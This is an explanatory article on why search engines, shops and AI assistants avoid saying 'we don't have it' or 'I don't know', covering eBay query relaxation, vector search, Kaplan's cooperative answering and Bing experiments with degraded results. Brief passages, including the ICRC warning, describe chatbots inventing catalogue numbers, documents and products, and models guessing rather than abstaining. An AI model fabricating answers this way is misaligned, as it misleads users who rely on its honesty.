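# Commercial pressure against saying "we don't have it" or "I don't know" in search, recommendation and AI assistants

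## What does it mean for a product to admit absence?

Online shops, library catalogues, streaming services, web search engines and AI assistants all receive requests for things they cannot supply. The shop does not stock the item, the library does not own the book, or the assistant's language model never learned the fact. An admission of absence is a plain statement to the user that the thing is missing, that the search did not find it, or that the system does not know it. Many products instead show something else, such as a similar item or a guess. Librarians and database researchers have worked on the choice between these responses since around 1980, and the makers of AI assistants now face it whenever a question goes beyond what their models know.

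### One search, five replies

A customer types "mtm special ops", the name of a military-style wristwatch, into Amazon's search box. Amazon has never sold the brand, because the maker keeps its watches off the site to preserve an exclusive image. These facts come from the Ninth Circuit's *Multi Time Machine v. Amazon.com* (2015), a US appeals court ruling in a trademark suit that the watchmaker brought. A shop in Amazon's position could reply in at least five ways:

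- **An empty page.** The customer sees no products and no explanation.
- **A statement of absence alone.** The page reads "We do not sell MTM watches" and offers nothing further.
- **A labelled substitute.** The same statement appears above a list of other military-style watches. Each of these is a near-miss substitute, an item that meets part of the request and takes the place of the thing requested.
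- **An unlabelled substitute.** The other watches appear without the statement. Amazon chose this. Its page repeated the search words above a bar reading "Showing 10 Results", then listed watches by Luminox, Chase-Durer and others under their own names, with two books among them.
- **An invented item.** An AI shopping assistant describes an MTM model that does not exist, or quotes a price for a watch the shop has never stocked.

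An empty page is a weak admission of absence, because users may not notice that the search found nothing. In *Is Your UI Causing Zero Search Results Pages?*, the designer Greg Nudelman describes a search page on the financial site Morningstar where the only sign of failure was tiny text reading "1-0 of 0". Nudelman expects customers who miss such a sign to run the same query several times.

Invention is a newer problem. A conventional search engine lists entries from its index, so it may show the wrong watch but will not make one up. A language model composes its reply word by word, so it can. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) warned users of its archives about this in December 2025, according to Library Learning Space (2026). The ICRC's *Important notice* describes chatbots that produce fake catalogue numbers, fake document descriptions and references to platforms that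 never existed. The ICRC also says that these tools "cannot indicate that no information exists". That claim is too strong, since assistants sometimes say they do not know, but the warning about fake references does not depend on it.

### Kinds of absence

A search produces a null result when it matches nothing in the collection. This can have several causes, and some kinds of absence never produce a null result. The honest reply depends on the case.

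The simplest case is an out-of-catalogue search, in which someone looks for a specific item that the service does not offer. Lamkhede and Das (2019), who both worked at Netflix, estimated in *Challenges in Search on Streaming Services* that these made up at least 13% of searches there. "We do not have it" is an accurate answer to such a search, but it may only be true for now. In *Rewriting Null E-Commerce Queries to Recommend Products*, Singh, Parikh and Sundaresan (2012) took 500,000 eBay queries that had matched nothing on sale and ran them against everything the site had offered in the previous year, and 22% matched something. "Not at the moment" would have served those buyers better than a flat no.

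Sometimes the shop has the item but the search misses it. Singh and colleagues give the example of a seller who lists a "universal clock key" while a buyer looks for a "size 5 clock key". Nudelman found customers of one retailer spelling "Stratocaster" as "Stradocaster" and "Staratcaster". Telling these people that the shop has no such item would be a false denial, a claim that something is absent or unknown when the product could have supplied it. The shop can honestly say only that nothing matched their words. The software often cannot tell whether the shop lacks the item or the search missed it, because the index returns nothing in both cases. Lamkhede and Das suggest partly remedying this by indexing every known film and series, including those Netflix does not offer, so that the system can recognise requests for them. They add that keeping such an index accurate in every language is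 very costly.

A recommendation system ranks a catalogue by estimated fit, so there is always a top result, however poor the fit. It returns nothing only if somebody sets a minimum standard. Web search has a similar problem with data voids, queries on which the web has little or no reliable material, because unreliable pages may still match the words. In both cases, the honest reply is that nothing fits well and these results are the closest.

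An AI assistant that answers from its training has no catalogue to check. Its "I don't know" means that the model lacks the answer, and leaves open whether one exists. "There is no such record" is a much stronger claim. The ICRC similarly says that a reference nobody can find in its archives may be an incomplete citation, a document in another institution or a chatbot's fabrication.

Finally, the question may rest on a false premise. In a shop that doesn't sell knives, a customer might ask which of the departments that sell knives also sell blade sharpeners. "None" is true, but it leaves the customer believing that the shop sells knives. It would be more useful to tell the customer that the shop doesn't sell them.

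### Zero hits in the library

Library catalogues offer the longest record of null results, and librarians mostly treated these results as faults. In *Does (No) Discovery Lead to (ILL) Delivery?*, Michaels and Cohen review studies of catalogue search logs from 1980 onwards and report that 40 to 54% of searches produced zero hits, which researchers often described as failure. Heather Moulaison found that a third of searches at a four-year college in March 2007 had no hits, and classed them as failed queries.

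Engineers tried to eliminate searches that returned no results. City, University of London's *Okapi '86* page describes a catalogue whose developers added spelling correction, a synonym table and word stemming to reduce failed searches. *Word Manipulation in Online Catalog Searching* describes a program that counted its results before displaying them. The program widened the search if the count was zero and narrowed it if the count exceeded 100.

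All this helps a reader who misspelled a title, but it does little for one who spelled it correctly and asked for a book the library does not own. Michaels and Cohen quote the librarian Thomas Peters, who pointed out in 1989 that such a person may be "perfectly content to learn that the library does not own the item sought".

Their own data, from Indiana University, show that a raw count of searches without results reveals little. In October 2015 the catalogue logged 69,670 such searches. The researchers removed more than half of these, 36,867, because they were blank searches, clicks on links inside catalogue records, subject browsing and similar entries. Of the 32,803 that remained, only 512 (1.56%) matched a request in the same month to borrow the item from another library. A year later the figure was 2.87%. The other users may have given up, found the item elsewhere or learned all they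 wanted to know, but the logs don't show which. The no-results page advised people to modify their search and did not mention interlibrary loan, the one service that could have supplied a book the library lacked.

### Kaplan and the misleading "none"

A null result can be correct and still mislead, and better matching cannot fix that. *Indirect Responses to Loaded Questions*, a 1978 paper by the computer scientist S. Jerrold Kaplan, explains how this happens with the example of the knives and sharpeners. Kaplan starts from the convention that people ask a question only when, as far as they know, more than one answer is possible. A customer who knew that no department sold knives would already know that the answer was "None" and would have no reason to ask. A listener can therefore infer that the customer believes some department does. A bare "None" reinforces this mistaken belief, because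 a cooperative speaker would have corrected it.

Kaplan defined a *presumption* of a question as a proposition that follows from all but one of its direct answers. "Which department sells knives?" presumes that some department sells them, because every direct answer except "None" implies it. A *presupposition* follows from every direct answer. "What day does John go to his weekly piano lesson?" presupposes that John takes weekly lessons, so no day is a correct answer if he does not.

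Kaplan called literal answers that ignore such beliefs "stonewalling". In one hypothetical exchange, a user asks a database which students got an F in a certain course and receives an empty list. The user asks whether anyone failed and is told no, then asks how many passed and is told zero. Only by asking a fourth question does the user learn that the course did not run that term. *An Overview of Cooperative Answering* (Gaasterland, Godfrey and Minker, 1992) retells a version from Kaplan's 1982 work in which a student hears that no one passed and may conclude that the course is very hard.

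Kaplan also built a system, CO-OP, that avoided this. It turned each question into a graph whose nodes were sets and whose links were relations between them. "Which students got Fs in Linguistics courses?" became a chain of four sets: students, Fs, courses and Linguistics. The user presumes that every connected piece of the chain has members, for example that there are students, that there are Linguistics courses and that some students got Fs. When the full query returned nothing, CO-OP ran each connected piece separately and reported the smallest one that failed. If the database held no Linguistics courses, the reply was "I don't know of any linguistics courses." The method needed no special knowledge of the subject and added no running time to queries that succeeded.

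The computation could grow with longer queries. Gaasterland and colleagues note that a query with *n* conditions contains 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 2 smaller ones, or 14 for a query with four conditions. Janas showed that a system can skip many of these, although the worst case remains exponential. The survey also describes work by Gal and Minker on failures that follow from a rule. If no professor can be a student, a search for professors enrolled in a class will fail next year too, and a reply that states the rule saves the user from trying again. For a sold-out item on eBay, the reply should instead advise the user to try again later.

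CO-OP also offered substitutes, and labelled them as such. When a user asked what Nasa Headquarters sponsored in numerical methods, the system replied that it knew of nothing, then suggested other projects that Nasa Headquarters sponsored. *Cooperative Answers in Database Systems*, by Gaasterland, Godfrey and colleagues, later combined such corrections with query relaxation, which means dropping or loosening parts of a query until something matches. Decades after CO-OP, Amazon's watch page showed related items without such an explanation.

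Much of this research drew on the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims for cooperative conversation, one of which is to assert only what one believes and has evidence for. According to the 1992 survey, the computer scientist Aravind Joshi extended this maxim to also rule out saying anything that may imply something the speaker believes to be false. A results page can't easily meet this standard. Every product name on Amazon's page was accurate, but a customer could still have wondered whether an MTM watch was listed further down.

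### When a substitute is what the user wants

Substitutes can be honest and useful. Lamkhede and Das report that some Netflix users who searched for "sharks", possibly hoping for *Jaws*, found and played *Piranha* films instead, so they still got something to watch. Singh and colleagues argue that buyers who did not know the right vocabulary would rather see close matches than an empty page. In *Search UX*, Scott (2019) found from usability tests at the research firm Baymard that people hesitate to shorten a failed query themselves because they cannot tell whether the next attempt will fail too. A site can help by testing shorter queries for them.

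It matters whether the user learns of the absence as well as whether substitutes appear, and a site can both disclose the absence and offer substitutes. Scott recommends that when a site finds a single workable alternative query, it should run that query automatically and post a notice that the original found nothing. If Amazon tells customers that it does not carry MTM, those who want only an MTM can stop looking, and those who would happily buy a Luminox lose almost nothing.

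Designers have reasons to hesitate. Lamkhede and Das point out that one query can match both available and unavailable titles, and the median query typed on a television at Netflix was three characters long, so a notice of absence could easily be wrong. Besides this technical worry, they had one that is at least partly commercial, because they did not know how such notices would affect users' opinion of the service.

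When people reach a dead end, according to Scott, some think of another way to look for the product and others leave the site. Those who leave typically search on Google instead, which Scott thinks almost always works. This is a good result for the customer, but the shop has lost the visit.

### Measuring the choice

Companies often settle design questions with an A/B test, which shows users one of two versions at random and compares their behaviour. Half the people who search for MTM might see "We do not sell MTM watches" above the other brands, while the other half see only the other brands. Because the split is random, a difference in behaviour too large to be luck must come from the notice rather than from differences between the shoppers.

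The measured result still depends on what the company counts. An engagement metric is a count of user activity, such as clicks, queries or return visits, that a company uses to judge a product. If it counts clicks, a shopper who opens six watches looking for an MTM logo adds six, while a shopper who reads the notice and leaves satisfied adds none.

For AI assistants, the counterpart of the notice is abstention, which means declining to answer, for example by replying "I don't know". To abstain at the right moments, a model needs a usable estimate of its own reliability. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so about 80 of every 100 answers given with 80% confidence should be correct. A well-calibrated model may still fail to abstain, because it can rate an answer at 10% and give it anyway.

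The guess rate measures that behaviour more directly, as the share of questions a model answers wrongly instead of abstaining, out of all those it fails to answer correctly. Suppose a model gets 60 questions out of 100 right, gets 30 wrong and abstains on 10. Its guess rate is 30 out of 40, or 75%. A model could get a guess rate of zero by refusing every question, including the 60 it would have got right. Each of those 60 refusals would be a false denial, the same mistake as telling the buyer of a clock key that the shop doesn't have it when it is in stock under another name.

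## How does a shop's search engine fill an empty page?

When a search finds nothing, many online shops loosen the query and show whatever then matches, a method called query relaxation. eBay described such a system in 2012, in the study by Singh and colleagues that the clock key example comes from. Later systems learn which words to drop, use a language model to rewrite the query, or skip word matching and return the products closest to the request.

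### The motive: lost sales

eBay's researchers wanted fewer empty pages because shoppers who met one bought less. A shopper whose visit included a null search bought at 0.63 times the rate of a shopper whose visit did not. The ratio was 0.68 for the site's heavy spenders, whom eBay calls power users, and 0.61 for novices. Singh and colleagues took this as a sign of frustrated buyers and lost revenue.

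The comparison can't show how much of the gap the empty page caused, because people who get null results tend to want different things from other shoppers. Their queries averaged 3.8 words, against 2.4 for queries that matched something. Each null query also appeared only about 1.5 times in eBay's data, compared with about 20 times for other queries. One shopper in the study wanted cheap spare parts for a Volitation toy helicopter, tried three wordings without success and left. If nobody was selling the parts, this shopper would probably have left without them whatever the page displayed, as would someone looking for an item that sold out last week.

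Suppose that 10% of shoppers with common wants buy, that 6.3% of shoppers with rare wants do, and that the results page affects neither group. If only the second group gets null results, the ratio of its buying rate to the first group's is still 0.63. There may also be a bias in the other direction. People who search many times in one visit are more likely to get a null result and may be keener to buy, which would hide some of the damage from empty pages.

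According to *Query Augmentation in an Ecommerce Search System*, lecture slides from IIT Kharagpur that cover eBay's research, novices are twice as likely to give up after seeing zero results, while power users usually reword the query. An automatic rewrite could therefore plausibly save some sales. An A/B test could measure how many, but Singh and colleagues evaluated their system in other ways.

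### Asking last year's stock

Dropping words at random finds more items but often the wrong ones. A shopper who typed "hk 450gt pro" wanted a model helicopter kit. Without the middle term, the query becomes "hk pro", which matches goods in eBay's motoring, electronics, collectibles, computing and sports categories. Singh and colleagues used expired listings to work out which part of the site the shopper had in mind. Their method has five steps:

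1. Run the full query against every item that was on sale at any time in the past 6 or 12 months. The 12-month archive was about 28 times the size of the live stock.
2. Sort the expired items that match by category. The share of matches in a category serves as the probability that the shopper wanted something from it.
3. Keep the categories whose share is well above the average.
4. Generate shorter versions of the query, starting with those that lose only one word.
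5. Run the shorter versions against live stock, but only within the categories kept in step 3, and show what matches.

The paper works through the query "state fair schnibbles pattern", which matched nothing on sale but did match 14 expired listings. Eight of these were in Quilt Patterns, four in quilting books, and one each in quilting kits and quilting tools. The system therefore searched Quilt Patterns. No three-word version of the query matched anything either, so the system tried pairs of words.

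| Shortened query | Matches across eBay | Matches within Quilt Patterns |
|---|---|---|
| state fair | 3,110 | 0 |
| fair pattern | 468 | 7 |
| state pattern | 328 | 8 |
| schnibbles pattern | 79 | 68 |
| state schnibbles | 0 | 0 |
| fair schnibbles | 0 | 0 |

"State fair" is also the title of a film, and without the category limit its 3,110 matches would have crowded out the other results. The limit removes all of them but keeps 68 of the 79 matches for "schnibbles pattern". The shopper gets 83 items, all quilt patterns.

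Even so, the shopper probably did not get the pattern they asked for. "State schnibbles" and "fair schnibbles" matched nothing on the site, so no live listing combined "Schnibbles" with either word. The 68 items were presumably other Schnibbles designs, and the remaining 15 were quilt patterns without that name. These were inexact but good substitutes. In eBay's logs, a power user typed a misspelled version of the same query, got nothing, and ended up buying a "schnibbles george quilt pattern".

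Searching by category also saved computing time. Running every version of a typical three-word query would take about eight searches, but the system ran an average of 2.8. It answered in 63 milliseconds, and shoppers expect results in a fraction of a second.

### How often eBay's substitutes were acceptable

Singh and colleagues replayed 120,000 null searches from eBay's logs, and the system found at least one item for 39% of them. Seven people also judged its output for 200 queries, with at least two judges for each query. The system had found at least one good item for 77.2% of the queries. That percentage must refer only to queries for which the system found something, because it found any item at all for only 39% of null searches.

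If the judged queries were typical of those the system could fill, 100 null queries would turn out as follows:

- About 30 shoppers see at least one acceptable item.
- About 9 see items, none of them acceptable.
- The other 61 still see an empty page.

The system inferred what category of product the shopper wanted for 63% of the replayed searches. So for about 24 of the 61, it had a category but found nothing suitable on sale. For the other 37, it could not infer a category.

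The paper also gives two figures for the share of null queries that match something from the past year's stock: the 22% from the test on 500,000 queries, and 63%. The higher figure fits the rest of the results better. The method can infer a category only if a query matches an expired item, so it could hardly have filled 39% of null queries if only 22% had such a match.

The judges' standard was lenient, since a page with 83 items passed if one of them was good. The judges also had to guess from a few words what a stranger wanted. Singh and colleagues therefore also looked at 100,000 visits in which a power user got no results, reworded the query and bought something. The categories that the system inferred from the failed query included the exact category of the purchase in 55% of cases, and matched it at a broader level of eBay's category tree in 74%. All of these visits ended in a purchase,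 so they are weak evidence about shoppers who wanted something eBay did not have.

### Loosening a value instead of dropping a word

A search engine can also relax a query by keeping every part of it and accepting values close to the ones requested. *Efficient Query Rewrite for Structured Web Queries* (Gollapudi, Ieong and colleagues, 2011) uses the example "50 inch samsung led tv". At the time, Samsung made LED televisions with 46-inch and 55-inch screens but not 50-inch, so a literal search found nothing. Dropping "50 inch" would bring in 32-inch sets as well as these close matches.

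The Microsoft researchers instead gave each possible change a distance between 0 and 1. In their example, a 52-inch screen is 0.1 away from a 50-inch one, and a 32-inch screen is 0.8 away. Sony is 0.2 away from Samsung, and an old cathode-ray set is 1.0 away from an LED set. The system looks for the relaxed query that returns at least the required number of items with the smallest average distance from the request.

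Finding the best relaxed query is NP-hard, which means that no known method does it quickly in every case. Checking each candidate against the full database would also take too long, so the system estimates the number of matches from stored counts. The paper's example database holds ten televisions. Eight are made by Samsung or Sony, eight are LED or LCD sets, and seven have screens of 46, 50 or 52 inches. For a query that accepts all these values, the estimate is

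10 × 8/10 × 8/10 × 7/10 ≈ 4.5 televisions.

Only three of the ten actually fit. The estimate is too high because it treats brand, screen type and size as independent. The researchers also tried a version that accounts for the links between them.

This method estimates which parts of a request the shopper would give up, whereas word dropping leaves that to chance. The estimate can be wrong for a particular person. Someone who already owns Samsung equipment may care far more about the brand than about two inches of screen. A shop can reduce the harm by showing what it changed. Gollapudi and colleagues reproduce an Amazon page from the time for the query "$1600 prada handbags", which had no exact matches. Amazon dropped different terms in turn and listed the results of each shortened query separately.

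### Learning which words to drop

eBay did not settle on the category method. Tan, Xu and colleagues (2017), in *Query Rewrite for Null and Low Search Results in eCommerce*, report that the company's search engine was then dropping words at random, up to a certain share of the query, and relying on a ranking model to push the better items up the page. For "led brake light nano made in taiwan", this could preserve "made in taiwan" and lose the brake light. They considered the 2012 method too expensive to reproduce, because it required a second, constantly changing database at least as large as the live stock.

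The replacement system labels the words in a query by importance. Brands, product names and the first noun phrase rank highest, followed by colours, materials, sizes and adjectives, and then words like "and". The system drops the least important words first, so "10w high quality speaker 6ohm" loses "6ohm" and keeps "speaker". It must also recognise brands that look like ordinary words. "Watt" is usually a unit of power, but in a search for a spaghetti platter it is a pottery brand.

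If a query has few words, the system replaces one instead of removing one. It scores each candidate by multiplying two probabilities, one based on how often shoppers have swapped one word for the other during a visit and the other on how likely the new wording is as a query. "Iphone watch" becomes "apple watch" rather than "iphone clock". The researchers attribute this to "watch" being much more likely to follow "iphone" in a query than to be swapped with "clock". The system leaves the query unchanged if no candidate is more likely than the original.

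Tan and colleagues tested both methods on 3,000 queries with few or no results, and compared the rewrites with what the shoppers typed next. The shopper's next query was among the system's top five suggestions for 54.6% of queries with the dropping method and 66.4% with the replacement method. Short queries were the hardest to rewrite, because each word carries more of the meaning. For example, removing "30" from "Boden shoes 30" turns a search for children's shoes into a search for women's shoes.

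In *QueryNER*, Palen-Michel, Liang and colleagues (2024) extended the labelling to whole phrases, such as "made of velvet" or "1 pair". On 5,471 eBay queries with few or no results, they compared dropping one random phrase (never the product type) with dropping two random words. Both methods added similar numbers of items, but dropping a phrase reduced relevance less. This may be partly because it removed fewer words, since phrases averaged 1.6 words.

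By this time, Tan and colleagues also wanted to repair queries with few results, not just those with none, and gave ten items as an example of the minimum. Three results for a common product may well mean that the search missed something. But if the product is rare, three exact matches may be everything the shop has, and a minimum of ten will add at least seven substitutes.

### Rewriting with language models

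The newest systems write a new query. Yetukuri and Khan (2025), in *Intent-Aware Neural Query Reformulation for Behavior-Aligned Product Search*, trained models on four weeks of eBay searches. Their training data included pairs of queries from a single visit in which the shopper replaced the first query with a second that led to a purchase or other activity. The best model changed the query in 99% of cases. A simple program that dropped words at random did so in 33%, partly because it didn't change queries of three words or fewer.

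A model that can rewrite nearly any query helps fill empty pages, but the new query may be for a different product. Yetukuri and Khan sorted their query pairs by how closely the second query preserved the shopper's intent. Their examples of the "same intent" include changes from "nike air jordan 4" to "nike air jordan 11" and from "iphone 11 unlocked" to "iphone 14 unlocked", which are different shoes and different phones. The logs record what people searched for next, and some may have changed their search because they could not get what they first wanted. A model trained on such pairs can learn to treat a product that shoppers settled for as equivalent to the one they wanted.

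Another eBay system adds detail the shopper never gave. In *AI Guided Accelerator For Search Experience*, Yetukuri, Elyasi and colleagues (2025) had a language model propose alternatives to queries shoppers made partway through a visit. For "18k gold diamonds necklace" it suggested versions with the brand names Tiffany, Cartier and Van Cleef & Arpels. These suggestions raised the click-through rate by 32.2% and conversions by 38.3% compared with eBay's existing list of related searches. The gains are for related searches in general, so they are little evidence of how well the system works when a search returns nothing. The system can also group items under the alternative query that found them, so the shopper can at least see that the query has changed.

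Loosening a request with a language model can make results worse unless something checks them. *LEAPS* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has run on the AI search service of Taobao, the Chinese shopping site, since August 2025. It handles long requests, such as a men's linen blazer that costs 500 to 800 yuan, suits a beach wedding and is neither solid black nor boldly patterned. One model turns the request into several looser queries. A second model then compares each item found with the original request, using the item's title, reviews and the text in its images, and rejects items that do not fit.

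To train the first model, the researchers split each request into a product and its attributes, then ran different combinations of the attributes through Taobao's search engine. The second model measured the share of relevant results, and the best four combinations became training examples. This taught the first model, for instance, that it can drop "quiet", which sellers often omit, from "quiet portable air conditioner". A final round of training rewarded it for the total number of different relevant items its queries found. The researchers left out requests for which they expected fewer than 10% of the search slots to yield a relevant item, because these made training unstable. The final round therefore included few requests that Taobao could barely meet.

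To compare the parts of the system, Wang and colleagues asked trained annotators to judge the relevance of the top 20 items. Precision is the share of displayed items that are relevant, and recall is the share of relevant items that the system displays. Taobao's ordinary search had a precision of 0.62 and a recall of 0.58. With the loosened queries alone, recall rose to 0.85 but precision fell to 0.48, so more than half of the displayed items were irrelevant. With both models together, precision was 0.79 and recall was 0.82.

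In a one-month A/B test in July 2025, the share of these long queries that returned at least ten relevant items rose from 77.0% to 91.4%, and clicks per visit rose from 0.82 to 1.18. This is much stronger evidence than eBay had in 2012, because the comparison was randomized and the system checked relevance. *Relevance Matters* (2026) describes a similar change at JD.com, another large Chinese retailer. The company trained its query-rewriting model to judge relevance as well, and an A/B test showed more relevant results and more purchases per user.

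Taobao's check does not shorten the page, because if the second model rejects many of the items on the first page, the system fetches more and merges them in until the page is full. Researchers differ on which items count as relevant. When Wang and colleagues tested their system on a public set of Amazon searches, they counted both exact matches and substitutes as correct, which they describe as common practice in e-commerce. By that standard, a page of good substitutes for a product the shop does not sell gets a perfect score.

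### Vector search and the nearest product

Everything described so far starts with a failed match, which the software can detect. Vector search removes that signal. A model converts each product and each query into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and places those with similar meanings close together. The search engine then returns the products whose vectors are most similar to the query's, up to a fixed number *K*. This lets a search for "carpet" find a listing for a "rug".

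Vector search returns the *K* nearest products, however far away they are. In *Relevance Filtering for Embedding-based Retrieval* (2024), Rossi, Yang and colleagues at Walmart point out that keyword matching limits the number of results by itself, whereas vector search "has no natural cutoff". If the shop has only one relevant product, the other *K* − 1 results are irrelevant, and if it has none, all *K* are. A vector search for the MTM watch would return the watches most like it.

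The paper gives a milder example from Walmart's site. In a search for "starbucks pineapple passion fruit juice", only two of the first ten products were what the customer asked for. The rest included Starbucks drinks in other flavours, passion fruit juice from Welch's and pineapple juice from Dole. Walmart combines keyword and vector search, and most of the errors came from vector search.

The software cannot reliably tell from a low similarity score that the shop has nothing suitable. Training teaches the model to score relevant products above irrelevant ones for the same query, but it does not give any particular score a fixed meaning across queries. A score of 0.7 could be an excellent match for one query and a bad one for another.

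Li, Lv and colleagues (2021), in *Embedding-based Product Retrieval in Taobao Search*, report that vector search improved Taobao's results at first. Complaints later increased because the method could not ensure that products matched the exact words of a query. Taobao then added a filter that removed about 30% of the products vector search had found.

Other companies have set a minimum score, as in *An Embedding-Based Grocery Search Model at Instacart* (2022). But Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) warn in *pEBR* that using the same cutoff for every query lets through too many irrelevant products on rare queries. A shop is most likely to have nothing to offer for those queries.

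With no cutoff, the number of null results falls to zero whatever the shop stocks. Some vendors sell this as an achievement. Lucidworks' *Death of the No Results Query* advertises a product called Never Null and tells retailers they need a search engine that "never ever returns a zero results page". The company says a large retailer cut zero-result queries by 91% and raised its average order value by 28%. These numbers come from an advertisement, so they are evidence only of what the vendor promises. Even if the 91% is accurate, it doesn't measure how many shoppers found what they had searched for.

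### What shoppers make of "no results"

Scott, reporting on Baymard's usability tests in 2019, found that a "no results" page does little harm unless it leaves shoppers with no way forward. Many sites offered only tips, such as checking the spelling or using fewer words. Shoppers rarely read them, and those who did often could not tell which word had caused the problem. Links to a relevant category worked better. A shop that has no red winter jackets, for example, can link to its other winter jackets.

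By Scott's count, 45% of sites offered fewer than half of the six kinds of help that Baymard recommends, which also include alternative queries and contact details for staff. Baymard's undated page *699 ‘No Results Page’ Design Examples* puts the share of sites with a dead end at 68%. The two figures probably differ in date or criteria, but either one means the problem was common.

Shops have a good reason to relax queries, because many null results are wrong. Baymard rated more than 170 sites and apps for its 2026 benchmark and found that 56% did not support search adequately. At Home Depot, a search for a refrigerator by capacity and style returned nothing, although 45 products on the site had both features. At Pep Boys, a search for the exact name of a tyre failed even when the shop sold it. When a search for an exact name or model number failed, shoppers in Baymard's tests quickly concluded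 that the site did not carry the product.

Shoppers can draw the same conclusion from a page that has results. When a search for a type of product brought up poor or limited results, participants often assumed they were seeing the shop's full selection and stopped looking. Filling the page with weak matches therefore does not reliably keep people on the site, and it can hide stock that a better search would have found.

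A shop can solve either problem without hiding that the original search failed. *eBay's "fewer words" search* (Jason, 2005), a post on a design blog, describes an eBay search for a "Ludwig Fab 4 Classic" drum kit that returned zero results. eBay told the shopper so, then offered shorter versions of the query with the number of items each would find, so the shopper could choose which words to give up.

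Such a notice is wrong when the search behind it misses matching items. Morton, in *eBay Search*, relays a more recent complaint from a user who typed "plink variety pack". eBay said it had found nothing and was showing results for "pink variety pack" instead. The first seven items were the ones the user wanted, and five of them had that user's exact phrase, "plink variety pack", in the title.

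## Can worse results earn a company more?

Worse results can earn a company more, at least for a while. In one Microsoft experiment, a bug gave some users of its search engine, Bing, very poor results, and those users searched more and brought in more money. How long the gain lasts depends on whether users start coming back less often and whether they have anywhere else to go. Most of the evidence is about poor results in general, with very little about pages that hide the fact that nothing matched the search.

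### The Bing bug

Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012), a team at Microsoft, describe the case in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*. The experiment was an ordinary A/B test, except that the bug spoiled the main search results for one of the two groups. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10%, and revenue per user rose by more than 30%. ("Distinct" means that if someone repeats the same query within half an hour, it counts once.)

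The bug was a great success by the company's own measures. Bing's executives had set two top-level goals, a larger share of all web searches and more revenue per search, and many projects had incentives to raise those numbers.

Kohavi and colleagues attribute the rise to two effects. People who did not find what they wanted searched again, and they clicked on more ads because the ads looked better next to the worse results. If queries rose by 10% and revenue by 30%, revenue per query rose by about 18% (1.30 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 1.18). The increase in revenue per query therefore contributed more to the extra revenue than the additional searches did.

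The researchers compare this to a shop that raises its prices. Takings go up at first, then customers drift to competitors. If short-term measurements matched Bing's long-term goals, they write, "we would intentionally degrade quality to raise query share and revenue". They say this would be a mistake because customers would later leave, but the two headline figures do not measure that loss.

### Why Bing counts visits

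To find a safer measure, Kohavi and colleagues split the number of queries Bing receives in a month into three factors:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × distinct queries per session

A session starts with a query and ends once the user has been inactive for 30 minutes. The three factors behave differently. Suppose a search engine has 100,000 users and earns 5 cents per query, then makes its results worse, with the same immediate effects as the Bing bug.

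| | Users | Sessions per user | Queries per session | Total queries | Revenue per query | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 100,000 | 10 | 2.0 | 2,000,000 | 5.0¢ | $100,000 |
| Month 1 | 100,000 | 10 | 2.2 | 2,200,000 | 5.9¢ | $129,800 |
| Month 3 | 100,000 | 9 | 2.2 | 1,980,000 | 5.9¢ | $116,820 |
| Month 6 | 90,000 | 8 | 2.2 | 1,584,000 | 5.9¢ | $93,456 |

In the first month, every metric the executives watch improves. By month 3, people visit 10% less often and total queries have fallen below their starting point, but revenue is still well up. The company doesn't earn less than before until month 6, after some users have left altogether. In this example, total visits must fall by about 9% to cancel the gain in queries and about 23% to cancel the gain in revenue. A company that watches only revenue would therefore notice the problem last, and wouldn't notice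 it at all if visits never fell that far.

An A/B test cannot detect the loss of users in the last row, because the experimenters decide how many people go into each group. Queries per session are hard to interpret, because a rise may mean that people have to work harder for an answer, and a fall may mean that they found it quickly or gave up. The researchers want this number to fall only if users still complete their tasks, which is hard to observe.

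Bing made sessions per user a key component of the measure it uses to judge experiments, reasoning that satisfied users come back more often. Kohavi and colleagues would have preferred to count tasks per user, but they had no good way to tell where one task ends and the next begins. They accept revenue as a measure, but want it to rise without reducing engagement measures such as sessions per user.

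The same problem can arise when a search engine buys ads to attract visitors. It might bid more for ads that lead to long sessions with many queries, but Kohavi and colleagues warn that those sessions may be long because the ads brought people to mediocre results.

### Making results worse on purpose

Other Microsoft researchers deliberately degraded search results to see whether people would return less often. Song, Shi and Fu (2013) report the experiment in *Evaluating and Predicting User Engagement Change with Degraded Search Relevance*. The experiment ran for 47 days from January to March 2011 on a large US search engine and involved 2.2 million users. The researchers do not name the engine, but they thank two Bing teams for their support.

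One group of users kept the normal ranking, while the other got an older, less sophisticated one. The older ranking changed or reordered at least one of the top ten results for almost every query, although many common queries kept the same top three or five. Some results were much worse. For "yahoo email", the normal ranking put the right page first, while the older one put the general Yahoo homepage first, followed by a how-to article and a Wikipedia page.

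Queries per session rose immediately, as they had with the bug. On the first day, there were 3.66 per session in the degraded group and 3.57 in the other, a difference of more than 2%. The share of successful queries dropped immediately. A query counted as successful if the user then clicked a result and stayed on it for more than 30 seconds.

Sessions per user changed more slowly. They rose in the degraded group for the first three days, then gradually fell. The difference took almost two weeks to become statistically significant, so the early rise may have been chance. It could also have been real, since someone who fails to find an answer and tries again an hour later starts a new session. Either way, a company that stopped the test after three days could have concluded that the worse ranking was an improvement. Song and colleagues advise running such experiments for at least two weeks.

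Users with the degraded ranking were active on an average of 4.500 days, compared with 4.515 for the others, a drop of only about 0.3%. They were no more likely to abandon the search engine during the experiment. But most people look only at the top few results, so many users in the degraded group may hardly have noticed a difference.

To study people who did see bad results, the researchers had human assessors rate the top results for queries that returned different results in the two groups. The researchers selected about 450 queries whose first three results had become much worse. They then followed users who ran one of these queries for the first time after the third week, 5,134 in the degraded group and 5,287 in the other.

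- **Visits.** Daily sessions per user fell by about 5% in the first few days after the bad result, and by as much as 20% at the worst point.
- **Searches.** The number of different queries per user rose for six or seven days, then fell below the level of the other group.
- **Difficulty.** The share of simple queries, in which people mostly want a particular site, rose from around 40% to as much as 64%.

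This suggests that people mostly kept using the search engine but stopped trusting it with difficult questions. They still used it to reach Facebook or Amazon, and may have taken those questions elsewhere. Another common metric, the share of queries that led to a click, was also misleading. It dropped in the first week and then recovered, because the remaining queries were easier.

Measures of success can give an earlier warning than visits. Song and colleagues trained a model to predict whether a frequent user would visit more or less the following week. The model did little better than chance when it used only past sessions, but it reached 72% accuracy when it also used features such as the number of clicks and the length of sessions.

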